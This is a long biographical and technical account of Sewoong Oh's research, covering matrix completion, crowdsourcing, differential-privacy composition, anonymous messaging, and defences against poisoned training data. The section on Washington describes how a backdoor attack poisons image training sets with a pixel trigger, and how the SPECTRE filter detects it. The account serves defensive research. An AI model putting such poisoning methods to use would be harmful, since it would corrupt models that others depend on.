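# Sewoong Oh: career and research from matrix completion to private and robust machine learning

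## Stanford, 2005 to 2011: recovering a matrix from a few of its entries

Sewoong Oh is a professor of computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle. According to his homepage, he works on private, secure and robust machine learning and on the data used to train models. After a doctorate at Stanford, he spent a year and a half as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, where he began to apply low-rank methods to crowdsourcing (paying many people of unknown reliability to answer small questions). He joined the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in July 2012 and moved to Washington in January 2019. Oh's curriculum vitae (2022) also lists a post as staff research scientist at Google from March 2022.

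His degrees are all in electrical engineering. He studied at Seoul National University from 1998 to 2002 for his first degree and came to Stanford in September 2005 with a Samsung Fellowship. He finished his master's degree there in June 2007 and began his doctorate that autumn. The title page of his thesis, *Matrix Completion: Fundamental Limits and Efficient Algorithms* (2010), is dated December 2010, while his CV and homepage put the end of the doctorate in 2011. In his CV, Oh lists one adviser, Andrea Montanari, who held posts in both electrical engineering and statistics at Stanford. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Sewoong Oh* entry also lists the information theorist Thomas Cover. The CV is the more direct source, and Cover is not a coauthor of any paper Oh lists from those years.

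### Low rank and missing entries

A matrix is a table of numbers, and its rank is the smallest number of basic rows that can be combined to produce all its rows. Suppose a matrix has two rows, (1, 2) and (3, ?), with one number missing. In general that number could be anything, but if the matrix has rank 1, the second row must be a multiple of the first. It must be three times the first, so the missing number is 6. Matrix completion fills in missing numbers in this way, by assuming that the matrix has low rank. It can fail even for a matrix this small. If the rows were (0, 2) and (0, ?), any number in the gap would give a matrix of rank 1.

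The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of components ordered by size. Each component is a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern and by a number, the singular value, which measures the component's size. The completed table above has a single component, with column pattern (1, 3) and row pattern (1, 2). Its singular value is √50, or about 7.07, when both patterns are scaled to length 1. A matrix of rank r has exactly r nonzero singular values. For any matrix, the sum of the r largest components is its best approximation of rank r.

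A low-rank matrix can be described by far fewer numbers than it has entries. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and rank 10. Ten basic rows take 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 numbers. Each of the other 990 rows is a combination of those ten and takes ten coefficients, which adds 9,900 more. The total is 19,900 free numbers, about 2 per cent of the million entries. In general, an n × n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) free numbers.

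No method can recover every such matrix from fewer entries than that. A random sample must be larger still, on the order of n log n entries, to include an entry from every row and every column.

The standard example was Netflix. In 2006 the company released about 100 million ratings that some 500,000 customers had given to some 20,000 films, roughly one per cent of the full table, and challenged researchers to predict the rest. Low rank is a plausible assumption if a few factors explain most of people's taste in films.

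### OptSpace

In what follows, M is the n × n matrix to be recovered, r is its rank, and m is the number of observed entries. The mathematical study of the problem began with Candès and Recht (2008), *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*. They proved that a practical computation recovers most low-rank matrices exactly from a small random sample of entries, but their sample was still well above order nr, the size suggested by counting the matrix's free parameters. Oh worked on this gap with Montanari and Raghunandan Keshavan, of the same Stanford department. Keshavan, Montanari and Oh (2009), *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries*, presented their algorithm, which they later named OptSpace.

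The algorithm fills the gaps in the observed table with zeros. It then trims the table by setting to zero every row or column with more than twice the average number of observed entries. Next, it computes the SVD of the trimmed table, keeps the r largest components and multiplies the result by n²/m. This scaling makes up for the zeros in the gaps. If one entry in twenty is present, the zero-filled table is on average a twentieth of the true one.

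The last step, which the three call cleaning, improves this estimate by gradient descent. The algorithm writes the estimate as a product XSYᵀ, where X and Y are n × r matrices that hold the column and row patterns and S is a small r × r matrix. The fitting error is

F(X, Y) = min over S of ½ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − (XSYᵀ)ᵢⱼ)²,

with the sum running over the observed entries only. For given X and Y, finding the best S is ordinary least squares. The algorithm then shifts X and Y a little in the direction in which F falls fastest, and repeats.

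F is not convex and can have several local minima, so descent from an arbitrary start may end at the wrong one. The SVD step is important because, given enough entries, it produces a starting point so close to M that F is nearly quadratic in that region, with its minimum at M.

A sequel, *Matrix Completion from Noisy Entries* (Keshavan, Montanari and Oh, 2009), explains why trimming helps even though it discards data. Its example is a table in which every entry is 1. Suppose that sampling reveals ε entries per row on average, however large the table. The one genuine component of the zero-filled table then has size about ε. By chance, however, some column receives far more entries, on the order of log n / log log n, and this column alone produces a component about as large as the square root of that number. As n grows, this accidental component outgrows the genuine one, which stays near ε.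 In a large enough table, the top of the SVD therefore reflects which column happened to be sampled most and carries no information about the hidden entries.

That growth is very slow, and the trouble is worse in real data, where some films have far more ratings than others. In a simulated 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of rank 3 with similarly lopsided sampling, the three true components stood out clearly after trimming. The cleaning step then fits all the observed data, including the trimmed entries. When more than about 15 n log n entries are sampled uniformly, no row or column is likely to cross the threshold, so trimming usually changes nothing.

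Keshavan and colleagues proved one theorem about the estimate after the SVD step and another about the final output. After the SVD step, with probability above 1 − 1/n³,

root mean square error ≤ C · M_max · √(nr/m),

where M_max is the largest entry of M in absolute value and C is a constant whose value they did not work out. Four times as many entries halve the bound. This theorem assumes little beyond random sampling and a limit on the size of the entries.

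Exact recovery takes two more assumptions. One is incoherence, a condition from Candès and Recht that the patterns in M spread over many rows and columns. A table of zeros with a single 1 in the corner has rank 1 but violates it badly: even a sample of 90 per cent of the entries misses the 1 one time in ten, and then nothing distinguishes the table from one that is all zeros. Numbers μ₀ and μ₁ measure how far M departs from an even spread, and μ is the larger of them. The other assumption concerns the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest singular value of M to the smallest that is not zero, which must stay bounded as the matrix grows. Cleaning then converges to M itself, with high probability, if

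m ≥ C′ · n r κ² · max(μ₀ log n, μ² r κ⁴).

With μ and κ fixed, this is on the order of nr times the larger of log n and r. For a small fixed rank, that is on the order of n log n, the number of entries needed to sample every row and column at least once, so no method can do better except in the constant. The second term grows with the sixth power of κ, so a condition number of 5 makes that term 15,625 times as large as a condition number of 1 does.

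### Comparison with nuclear-norm minimisation

Candès and Recht had instead picked the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, among all matrices that agree with the observed entries. Minimising the rank itself is computationally infeasible for large matrices. The nuclear norm is a convex substitute for the rank, so an algorithm minimising it can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, wherever it starts. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) and *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) later tightened the analysis.

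| Result | Method | Entries sufficient for exact recovery, up to a constant | Conditions on the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | nuclear norm | n^1.2 r log n | incoherence, rank at most about n^0.2 |
| Keshavan and colleagues | OptSpace | nr max(log n, r) | incoherence, bounded condition number |
| Candès and Tao | nuclear norm | nr log⁶ n (n log² n for bounded rank) | strong incoherence |
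| Recht | nuclear norm | nr log² n | incoherence |

Candès and Tao also showed that no method can recover a matrix from fewer than about nr log n entries. OptSpace matches this bound when the rank is small. For ranks above log² n, Recht's guarantee requires fewer entries than OptSpace's, and it needs no condition on the singular values. These formulas all omit constants, so nobody can tell from them where the two guarantees cross for a real matrix.

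Oh and his co-authors also reported that their method was fast enough to handle data sets with n around 100,000. Its SVD step takes on the order of m r log n operations, compared with n⁴ for the general-purpose solver that Candès and Recht had used. Faster solvers for the nuclear norm were appearing at the same time, however, so *OptSpace* (Keshavan and Oh, 2009) compared the OptSpace algorithm with several others on randomly generated matrices. One test used a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10, the same size as in the count above. From 50,000 entries, about two and a half times the number of free numbers, OptSpace recovered the matrix with a relative error of 0.00002 in 33 seconds. Singular Value Thresholding, a solver for the nuclear-norm problem, took 734 seconds and ended with an error of 0.34.

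Much of that failure must be due to the solver, because FPCA, which also uses the nuclear norm, reached 0.0006 on the same task. With 120,000 entries, every method did well. OptSpace's advantage was in the hard cases. Its own inventors ran these tests, using synthetic data.

### Noisy entries

Real ratings are never exact, and the same person may give a film three stars one day and four the next. *Matrix Completion from Noisy Entries* therefore treats observations of the form M + Z, where Z is noise. Under the same kind of assumptions as before, and provided the noise is not too large, Keshavan and colleagues proved for the output of OptSpace that

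root mean square error ≤ C′ κ² · (n√r / m) · ‖Zᴱ‖₂.

Here Zᴱ is the noise on the observed entries, with zeros elsewhere, and ‖Zᴱ‖₂ is its largest singular value. Independent random errors spread over all n components, so the largest singular value is small even when the total noise is not. For independent errors with standard deviation σ, the bound becomes σ√(C nr/m) when the condition number is bounded.

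For comparison, if an oracle revealed in advance a linear space of r(2n − r) dimensions containing M, only a least-squares fit would remain. Its error would be about σ√(2nr/m), the same formula with a different constant. The earlier nuclear norm guarantee in Candès and Plan's *Matrix Completion with Noise* (2009) was much weaker. They noted that, for worst-case noise, their analysis loses a factor of √n compared with the oracle.

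In practice the nuclear norm did far better than its guarantee. In experiments with matrices of rank 2, Candès and Plan found that its error was about 1.68 times the oracle's. Keshavan and colleagues reran one of these experiments, on 600 × 600 matrices with noise of standard deviation 1. OptSpace had a smaller error than the nuclear norm after a few rounds of descent, and after about ten its error was indistinguishable from the oracle's. With 72,000 of the 360,000 entries observed, the formulas give an error of about 0.18 for the oracle and 0.31 for the nuclear norm. OptSpace's practical advantage at low rank was therefore considerably smaller than the gap between the two theorems.

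### Limits and later work

The algorithm as first published has to know the rank. Keshavan and colleagues dismissed this as "a non-issue", since a user can simply try one rank after another. Keshavan and Oh soon had a better answer. They compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the trimmed table and choose the i that minimises

(σᵢ₊₁ + σ₁√(i/ε)) / σᵢ,

where ε is again the average number of observed entries per row. The ratio is small where the singular values drop sharply, and the square-root term discourages high ranks. They proved that this finds the true rank, with high probability, once ε exceeds a constant times r, the constant depending on κ.

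A high condition number was a problem in practice as well as in theory. When Keshavan and Oh tested OptSpace on matrices of size 1,000 and rank 10, raising the condition number κ from 1 to 5 increased the relative error from 0.00001 to 0.11, because the descent started too far from the smaller components. To fix this, they developed Incremental OptSpace, which finds the components one at a time, largest first, and runs the cleaning step after each. It reduced the error at κ = 5 to 0.00002, but at κ = 10 and rank 10 it also failed, with an error of 0.20, while the rival algorithms all succeeded.

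*Fast Exact Matrix Completion with Finite Samples* (Jain and Netrapalli, 2014) presented a later method of the same non-convex family that, in theory, removed the dependence on the condition number. It needed on the order of n r⁵ log³ n entries, which grows with the fifth power of the rank.

Of the assumptions, random sampling fits the motivating example worst, because people choose which films to watch and rate. Keshavan and colleagues conceded that in such data the observed entries are "far from uniformly random". Amit Singer and Mihai Cucuringu were already working on a test for whether a given pattern of observed positions determines a low-rank matrix. *Relative Error Bound Analysis for Nuclear Norm Regularized Matrix Completion* (2015) lists later variants, including "coherent" matrix completion, for matrices whose patterns are concentrated in a few rows or columns, and "universal" matrix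 completion, which looks for one set of positions that works for many matrices.

The assumption fails completely for networks of radio sensors, because a sensor detects only its neighbours and all the long distances are missing. Oh and Amin Karbasi of EPFL in Lausanne studied HOP-TERRAIN, an existing algorithm by which each sensor estimates its own position from its links to neighbours and a few anchors at known positions. In *Robust Localization from Incomplete Local Information* (2011), they proved that for n sensors scattered at random in a d-dimensional unit cube, the error is at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/d) / R, plus a vanishing term, where R is the radio range. Their 2010 conference paper on the algorithm won the Kenneth C. Sevcik Outstanding Student Paper Award at SIGMETRICS, a conference on the performance of computer systems.

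## MIT and Illinois, 2011 to 2018: unreliable workers and the cost of repeated privacy losses

Oh moved to MIT in January 2011 as a postdoctoral researcher in the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, where Devavrat Shah was his mentor. In July 2012 he became an assistant professor in the Department of Industrial and Enterprise Systems Engineering at Illinois. According to his CV, he was promoted to associate professor in August 2018, five months before he left for Washington.

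### Weighting the crowd's answers

Platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let a requester post thousands of small tasks, such as judging whether an image is suitable for children, and pay strangers a few cents to do them. Some workers are careless, and some answer at random to collect the fee. The requester usually can't rehire the reliable ones, because the crowd is large, anonymous and always changing. Requesters commonly ask several people each question and take the majority answer, but this counts a guesser's vote as heavily as an expert's.

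Oh worked on a better rule with Shah and David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT. They presented it in *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) and gave the full analysis in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011).

In their model, each of m tasks has a correct answer, +1 or −1. Worker j gives the correct answer with probability pⱼ, whatever the task. Someone with pⱼ = 1 never errs, and someone with pⱼ = ½ might as well toss a coin. The requester knows neither the answers nor the reliabilities. The quality of the crowd as a whole is

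q = average of (2pⱼ − 1)² over the workers,

which is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if nobody errs. A crowd in which 30 per cent of the workers are always right and the other 70 per cent guess has q = 0.3. The model also assumes that workers are right more often than wrong on average. Without that assumption, nobody could tell a perfect crowd from one that always gives the wrong answer.

The requester decides how many answers to buy per task, ℓ, and how many tasks to give each worker, r, and then matches tasks to workers at random. Once the answers are in, the algorithm repeats two updates:

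xᵢ→ⱼ = Σ Aᵢⱼ′ yⱼ′→ᵢ, summed over the other workers j′ who answered task i,

yⱼ→ᵢ = Σ Aᵢ′ⱼ xᵢ′→ⱼ, summed over the other tasks i′ that worker j answered.

Here Aᵢⱼ is the answer that worker j gave to task i, and y is the worker's weight. The current estimate of the task's answer is x, whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the confidence. The y values start as random numbers around 1, so the first round is close to a majority vote. After that, a worker gains weight by agreeing with the current estimates on other tasks. If those estimates all had size 1, a worker who agreed with eight out of ten would get a weight of 8 − 2 = 6, and one who agreed with five would get 0. A worker who agreed with only two would get −6, so the algorithm would reverse that person's votes.

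Both sums leave out worker j's own answer to task i, which would otherwise count as evidence for itself. Random matching also helps, because two workers in a large batch rarely share more than one task, so the pieces of evidence that reach a task are nearly independent. After the last round, the algorithm decides each task by a weighted vote, taking the sign of Σ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ→ᵢ summed over everyone who answered it.

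The method is related to OptSpace. In a table with a row for each task, a column for each worker and zeros where there is no answer, the expected value of each entry is proportional to the correct answer times (2pⱼ − 1). The expected table therefore has rank 1, and each column is a multiple of the list of correct answers. The two updates are almost the same as power iteration, a standard way to compute the largest component of an SVD.

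### The price of an accurate answer

When a fraction q of workers are perfect and the rest guess, ℓ votes, counted as +1 if right and −1 if wrong, add up to ℓq on average, with chance variation of about √ℓ. Majority voting is reliable only if ℓq is several times √ℓ, so the number of votes needed grows as 1/q². An oracle that knew who the perfect workers were would need only one of them per task. It would guess only if all ℓ workers were guessers, so its error rate is ½(1 − q)^ℓ, and the number of answers it needs grows only as 1/q.

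When q = 0.3, the oracle needs 11 answers per task to reach an error rate of 1 per cent, and a majority vote needs nearly 60. If q falls to 0.15, the oracle needs 25 and the majority vote about 240.

Karger and colleagues proved that their algorithm, which has no oracle, also needs a number of answers that grows only as 1/q. An error rate of ε takes at most

(32/q) · log(2/ε)

answers per task, provided that the batch is large and each worker does at least 1 + 1/q tasks. The second condition is there because a requester can't judge a worker from one or two answers. If r stays fixed and small while q falls, the cost in their guarantee grows as 1/q² again.

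The constant 32 is far too pessimistic for planning a budget. At q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 565 answers per task, many more than a plain majority vote needs. The algorithm did much better in simulations. With 1,000 tasks, q = 0.3 and ℓ = r, it outperformed majority voting with five or more answers per task. The predicted threshold is where (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1, which is 4.3 answers per task in this case. Below the threshold, further rounds make the errors worse, so it is best to stop after one.

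The three also tried the method on Mechanical Turk, where 28 people compared colours in 50 tasks. They estimated q at about 0.175 and expected the algorithm to beat majority voting at about five answers per task, but it took about eight. A requester's gain depends on the mix of workers as well as on q. When all workers are equally reliable, the algorithm has no reason to weight some more heavily than others, and the cost of majority voting also grows only as 1/q.

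### Choosing questions as the answers arrive

All these assignments are fixed in advance. A requester could instead look at the answers so far and buy more of them for the doubtful tasks. Karger and colleagues proved that, for the worst kind of crowd with a given q, even the best adaptive scheme needs a number of answers proportional to (1/q) log(1/ε). Adaptation could therefore improve only the constant factor. They attributed this to workers coming and going, which prevents a requester who finds a good worker from sending that person more tasks.

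They also gave an exception, a scheme that splits m tasks into groups of √m and gives each group to one new worker after another until two of them agree on every task in it. Two perfect workers always agree, while two guessers agree on a group of 100 tasks with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The scheme's error rate goes to zero as m grows, with slightly more than 2/q answers per task on average, or 6.7 at q = 0.3. No scheme with fixed assignments can do that with a fixed number of answers per task. But this scheme fails completely if the crowd has no perfect workers.

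Five years later Oh returned to the question with Ashish Khetan, his doctoral student at Illinois. In practice, requesters did save money by adapting. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, traced the discrepancy to the assumption that all tasks are equally hard. They gave each task a clarity λᵢ = (2aᵢ − 1)², where aᵢ is the probability that a perfectly careful worker would answer +1. An unambiguous image has λᵢ = 1, and one on which careful workers split three to one has λᵢ = ¼.

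Task i needs a number of answers proportional to 1/λᵢ. With fixed assignments, the requester doesn't know which tasks are hard and has to buy as many answers for every task as the hardest one needs. An adaptive scheme can buy roughly as many as each task needs. If half the tasks have λᵢ = 1 and half have λᵢ = ¼, the cost per task is proportional to 4 with fixed assignments and to 2.5, the average of 1 and 4, with an adaptive scheme, so fixed assignment costs 1.6 times as much.

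Khetan and Oh's scheme works in rounds. It buys a few answers for every task, settles the tasks whose weighted votes are decisive, and sends the others to new workers with a larger budget per task. The requester has to know in advance roughly how difficulty is distributed, and the proof that the scheme is optimal up to a constant assumes some information that a requester would have to estimate in practice.

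Oh and Shah also worked on rankings. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) scored each item by the share of time a random walk spends there. The walk is more likely to move from item i to item j the more often i has lost to j. Under a standard model in which j beats i with probability wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), they proved that the scores approach the true w values once the number of randomly chosen pairs grows faster than n log n, where n is the number of items. That number of pairs is close to the minimum for any method.

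### How privacy losses add up

At Illinois, Oh began working on privacy with Pramod Viswanath, of the electrical and computer engineering department, and Peter Kairouz, a doctoral student he and Viswanath co-supervised. Kairouz later went to Google.

Suppose that someone knows the incomes of everybody in a database except one person. An exact answer to the question of how many people in it earn less than $100,000 then reveals on which side of that line the last person falls. Random noise in the answer can hide this. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how well. A mechanism M, meaning a randomised procedure that turns a database into an output, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

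P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of outputs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. For the income question, noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people is enough, if it follows the Laplace distribution. A positive δ adds a small allowance for rare outcomes that may reveal much more.

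The noise in one answer protects little if people can repeat the question and average the noise away. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) asked how private k outputs are together if each is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Adding up the individual values gives a safe upper bound of kε and kδ. Dwork and two co-authors had shown in 2010 that the total ε is much smaller, growing roughly as √k when ε is small, if one accepts a slightly larger total δ, but nobody knew whether their bound was the best possible.

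Kairouz and colleagues treated the problem as a guessing game in which an attacker sees the outputs and has to decide whether a given person is in the database. Differential privacy limits how often the attacker can be right. For a single output with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attacker who initially considers both possibilities equally likely is right at most 52.5 per cent of the time.

They then constructed a mechanism that leaks as much as these limits allow. With probability δ, it reveals for certain whether the person is in the database. Otherwise it gives a hint, "in" or "out", which is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), again 52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1. A theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1953 implies that anyone with this mechanism's output can randomise it to simulate the output of any other (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism. An attacker with k such outputs could therefore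 simulate the outputs of any k of those mechanisms, even when each query depends on earlier answers, so no k of them can leak more than k copies of this one.

The copies are easy to analyse. Unless one of them gives the truth away, all that matters is how many hints point each way. Counting the cases gives the exact result: for every whole number i from 0 to k/2, the k outputs together are differentially private with

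total ε = (k − 2i)ε and total δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^k (1 − δᵢ),

δᵢ = Σ C(k, s) · (e^((k−s)ε) − e^((k−2i+s)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k, summed over s from 0 to i − 1,

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of k. The case i = 0 is essentially simple addition.

For 100 uses with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, simple addition gives a total ε of 10 and a total δ of 10⁻⁴. The figure of 10 covers the case in which all 100 hints are right, and the probability of that is about 10⁻²⁸. A right hint multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by e^0.1, and a wrong one divides them by the same factor. On average 52.5 hints are right and 47.5 wrong, so the exponents add up to only about 0.5, give or take 1. A much smaller total ε therefore covers everything except very rare runs of luck. Kairouz and colleagues also derived a simpler upper bound,

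total ε ≤ kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε√(2k log(1/δ̃)),

where δ̃ is the extra allowance for such runs. The first term is the average of 0.5, and the second covers bad luck. With δ̃ = 10⁻⁶, which barely changes the total δ, the example gives:

| Method | Total ε after 100 uses |
|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10 |
| Bound of 2010 | 6.3 |
| Simpler bound of Kairouz and colleagues | 5.8 |
| Their exact theorem | 4.8 |

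Under simple addition, keeping the total at 4.8 would limit each use to an ε of 0.048, which takes about twice as much noise. A total of 4.8 is still weak protection in the worst case, since e^4.8 is about 120. Typical outcomes are milder. After all 100 uses, an attacker with no other information would guess right about 69 per cent of the time.

The paper most emphasizes another version of the simpler bound, which replaces log(1/δ̃) with log(e + ε√k/δ̃). This saves a logarithmic factor when δ̃ is about as large as ε√k, but it makes no difference in the example. The improvement there from 6.3 to 5.8 comes entirely from the first term, which is half as large as in the older bound.

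A common mechanism, which adds noise from a two-sided geometric distribution to counts, leaks as much as the worst-case mechanism and so reaches the exact limit. But the theorem is the best possible only if one knows nothing about the mechanisms beyond ε and δ. For Gaussian noise, Kairouz and colleagues obtained a better result by analysing the noise directly. Their exact formula requires the same ε and δ for every use, but Murtagh and Vadhan later extended it to unequal values, as *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) recounts.

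### Anonymous messages and awards

Oh, Viswanath and Kairouz also worked with Giulia Fanti, a doctoral student at Berkeley who visited Oh's group from 2014 to 2016. They studied anonymous messaging apps such as Whisper and Yik Yak. When a message spreads from friend to friend in the usual way, its author tends to be near the centre of the group that has received it. Someone who knows the network and sees who has the message at one moment can therefore often find the author.

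Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues (2014), in *Spy vs. Spy*, moved the centre of the spread away from the message's author. Their protocol, called adaptive diffusion, has the author pass a token to a random friend, and the message then spreads evenly around whoever holds the token. The holder sometimes keeps the token and sometimes passes it on, always further from the author. The protocol sets the probabilities of these moves so that every recipient except the current holder is equally likely to be the author. They proved this for an infinite network without loops in which everyone has the same number of contacts. With three contacts each, at least 2,046 people have the message after 19 steps, and the best guess at the author has at most a 1 in 2,045 chance of being right. The protocol takes at most about twice as long as the fastest possible spread to reach a given number of people. In simulations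 on part of the Facebook network, which has loops and uneven numbers of friends, it still hid the author well.

The guarantee covers a single snapshot. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (2015), a longer sequel, adapted the protocol to hide the source from spies inside the network who record when a message reaches them. Rácz and Richey (2020) proved in *Rumor source detection with multiple observations under adaptive diffusions* that three independent snapshots are enough to find the source with constant probability, whichever version of adaptive diffusion the network uses.

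*Spy vs. Spy* won the best paper award at SIGMETRICS in 2015. In 2016 Oh received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, worth $457,685 over five years for research on "social computation". SIGMETRICS gave him its Rising Star award in 2017. His first Google Faculty Research Award, $50,000 for work on private data sharing, dates from 2016 or 2017. The list of honours in his CV gives 2016, but its list of grants gives 1 April 2017, and his homepage also gives 2017.

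## Washington and Google, 2019 to 2024: defending against poisoned data and protecting personal data

Oh joined the University of Washington in January 2019 as an associate professor in the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. The Allen School (2018) introduced him as a machine learning theorist known for his work on anonymous messaging and PacGAN. PacGAN trains an image generator by judging its pictures in batches, which reveals when it keeps producing the same few. At Washington, his group turned to models that learn from many people's data, where some contributors may tamper with their data and others may want theirs kept private.

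Oh also worked at Google. His CV lists him as a visiting scholar with its Cloud AI group in Mountain View from May to August 2017, and as a staff research scientist in Seattle from March 2022, a post he held alongside his professorship. A May 2024 paper still gives a Google address for him. By November 2026, his homepage described him as a full professor at Washington and did not list a post at Google. The University of Washington's *CSE 493S/599 Staff Info*, for a course he taught in spring 2026, did not list one either. No available source gives the date the Google post ended.

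### Finding the poisoned images

In a backdoor attack, someone corrupts training data so that the model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears but otherwise works normally. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, studied such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. Jonathan Hayase was Oh's doctoral student until 2026, and Weihao Kong, then at Washington, soon moved to Google Research. In the simplest attack they tested, the attacker takes 250 pictures of trucks, sets one pixel in each to a fixed colour, labels them "deer" and adds them to the training set. The trained model still classifies 92 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but labels 89 per cent of trucks with that pixel as deer.

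Tran and colleagues had proposed a defence in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). A hidden layer of a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation, which has 4,096 entries in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects the representations of all images with a given label, such as "deer". The defender then subtracts their average and uses an SVD to find the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned images often lie far along this direction because they share a trigger that the real deer images lack. The defender deletes the most extreme images and trains a new model on the rest.

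This filter misses weak poisons. Suppose that clean representations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones lie 6 units out in the second direction. They raise the variance there only to about 1.86, so the filter still uses the first direction, where the poisoned images are indistinguishable from the clean ones.

SPECTRE rescales the data before looking for outliers. It first keeps only the k largest SVD components of the representations, because a reliable robust estimate in all 4,096 dimensions would take roughly 4,096², or 17 million, images. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images from the mixed data, using a method from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when someone has corrupted a fraction of the data.

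The next step, whitening, uses these estimates to rescale the data so that the clean images have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance of 100 shrinks to 1 and the other stays at 1.86. The second direction now has the most variance, and the poisoned images lie six standard deviations out along it. Rescaling by the ordinary covariance of the mixed data would not work, because it would set the variance to exactly 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, and erase the difference.

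Each image then gets an outlier score,

τᵢ = hᵢᵀ Q hᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(4(Σ − I) / (λ − 1)),

where hᵢ is the whitened representation, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, I is the identity matrix and λ is the largest variance in any direction. The matrix Q gives each direction a weight, which is 1 for a direction with variance 1 and e⁴, or about 55, for the direction with the most variance. Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights. The score is a compromise between two simpler ones. The length of hᵢ counts all directions equally, so noise can drown a weak signal, while the distance along the top direction alone misses poison that is spread over several directions. In a test with 250 poisoned images and two different triggers, the two simpler scores left 69 and 97 of them in place, and the compromise left 30.

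SPECTRE deletes the images with the highest scores, and the user trains a new model on the rest. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose or which k works best, so SPECTRE tries every label with a range of values for k and keeps the combination with the highest average score. No fixed k worked well against every attack. With k = 100, for example, SPECTRE removed 87 per cent of the poison on average across the attacks but only 4 per cent in the worst case. With the automatic choice, it removed 98 per cent on average and 87 per cent in the worst case.

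The table gives the share of trigger-bearing test images that the model assigned to the attacker's label. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image has one of three altered pixels, and the test images have all three. The periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Filter of 2018 | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
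| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

The older filter made matters worse against 125 one-pixel images, because it deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in. SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125. It removed none without whitening, and 51 with ordinary instead of robust whitening. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 93 per cent. SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in a harder series of attacks, whose images looked like deer and would have passed a human check.

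These experiments all used CIFAR-10. Hayase and colleagues also set the number of deletions at 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess, though they found that the exact number of deletions mattered little.

An outside test of SPECTRE gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) examined attacks on methods that compress a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE detected the poisoned data in some cases, such as one with pictures of house numbers, but could not separate it from clean data in others, including some with CIFAR-10. The paper concluded that SPECTRE was not a reliable defence against its attack. The attack was new, and Hayase and colleagues had not designed SPECTRE for this setting. The result therefore shows that their success does not extend to every attack and setting, but it is weaker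 evidence about how well SPECTRE works against the original kind of attack.

Shuaiqi Wang, Hayase, Giulia Fanti and Oh extended the defence to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while the raw data stays on them. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses two models. One learns continually from all devices and does the main task. The other starts from scratch in each round, learns only from devices that pass a filter such as SPECTRE, and stops training early, before it can learn a backdoor. They proved that, in a simplified setting, this method prevents backdoors when the filter is SPECTRE, and that the filter fails there without robust whitening. Oh's group also published papers on new attacks in 2022 and 2023, and later used backdoor techniques to make model fingerprints.

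### Why robustness and privacy help each other

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. This also limits the harm from one person's false data, but many people submitting false data together can still distort the result. In *Robust and differentially private mean estimation*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2021) pointed out that in high dimensions each person's false data can look normal. Xiyang Liu was Oh's doctoral student. The third author, Sham Kakade, was then also at Washington and had worked with Oh and Kong on learning from many small data sets.

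If a dataset has 10,000 measurements per person, each with variance 1, a typical person lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, in a random direction. If 1 per cent of the people's records lie at that distance but all in one direction, they shift the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1, or one standard deviation.

Robust statistics can catch such a group, because a group that moves the mean far must also raise the variance in some direction. A standard filter finds the direction with the most variance, deletes points far out along it, and repeats until the variance is not too large in any direction. If a fraction α of the data is corrupt, the remaining error is on the order of α√log(1/α), about 0.02 in the example, regardless of the number of dimensions.

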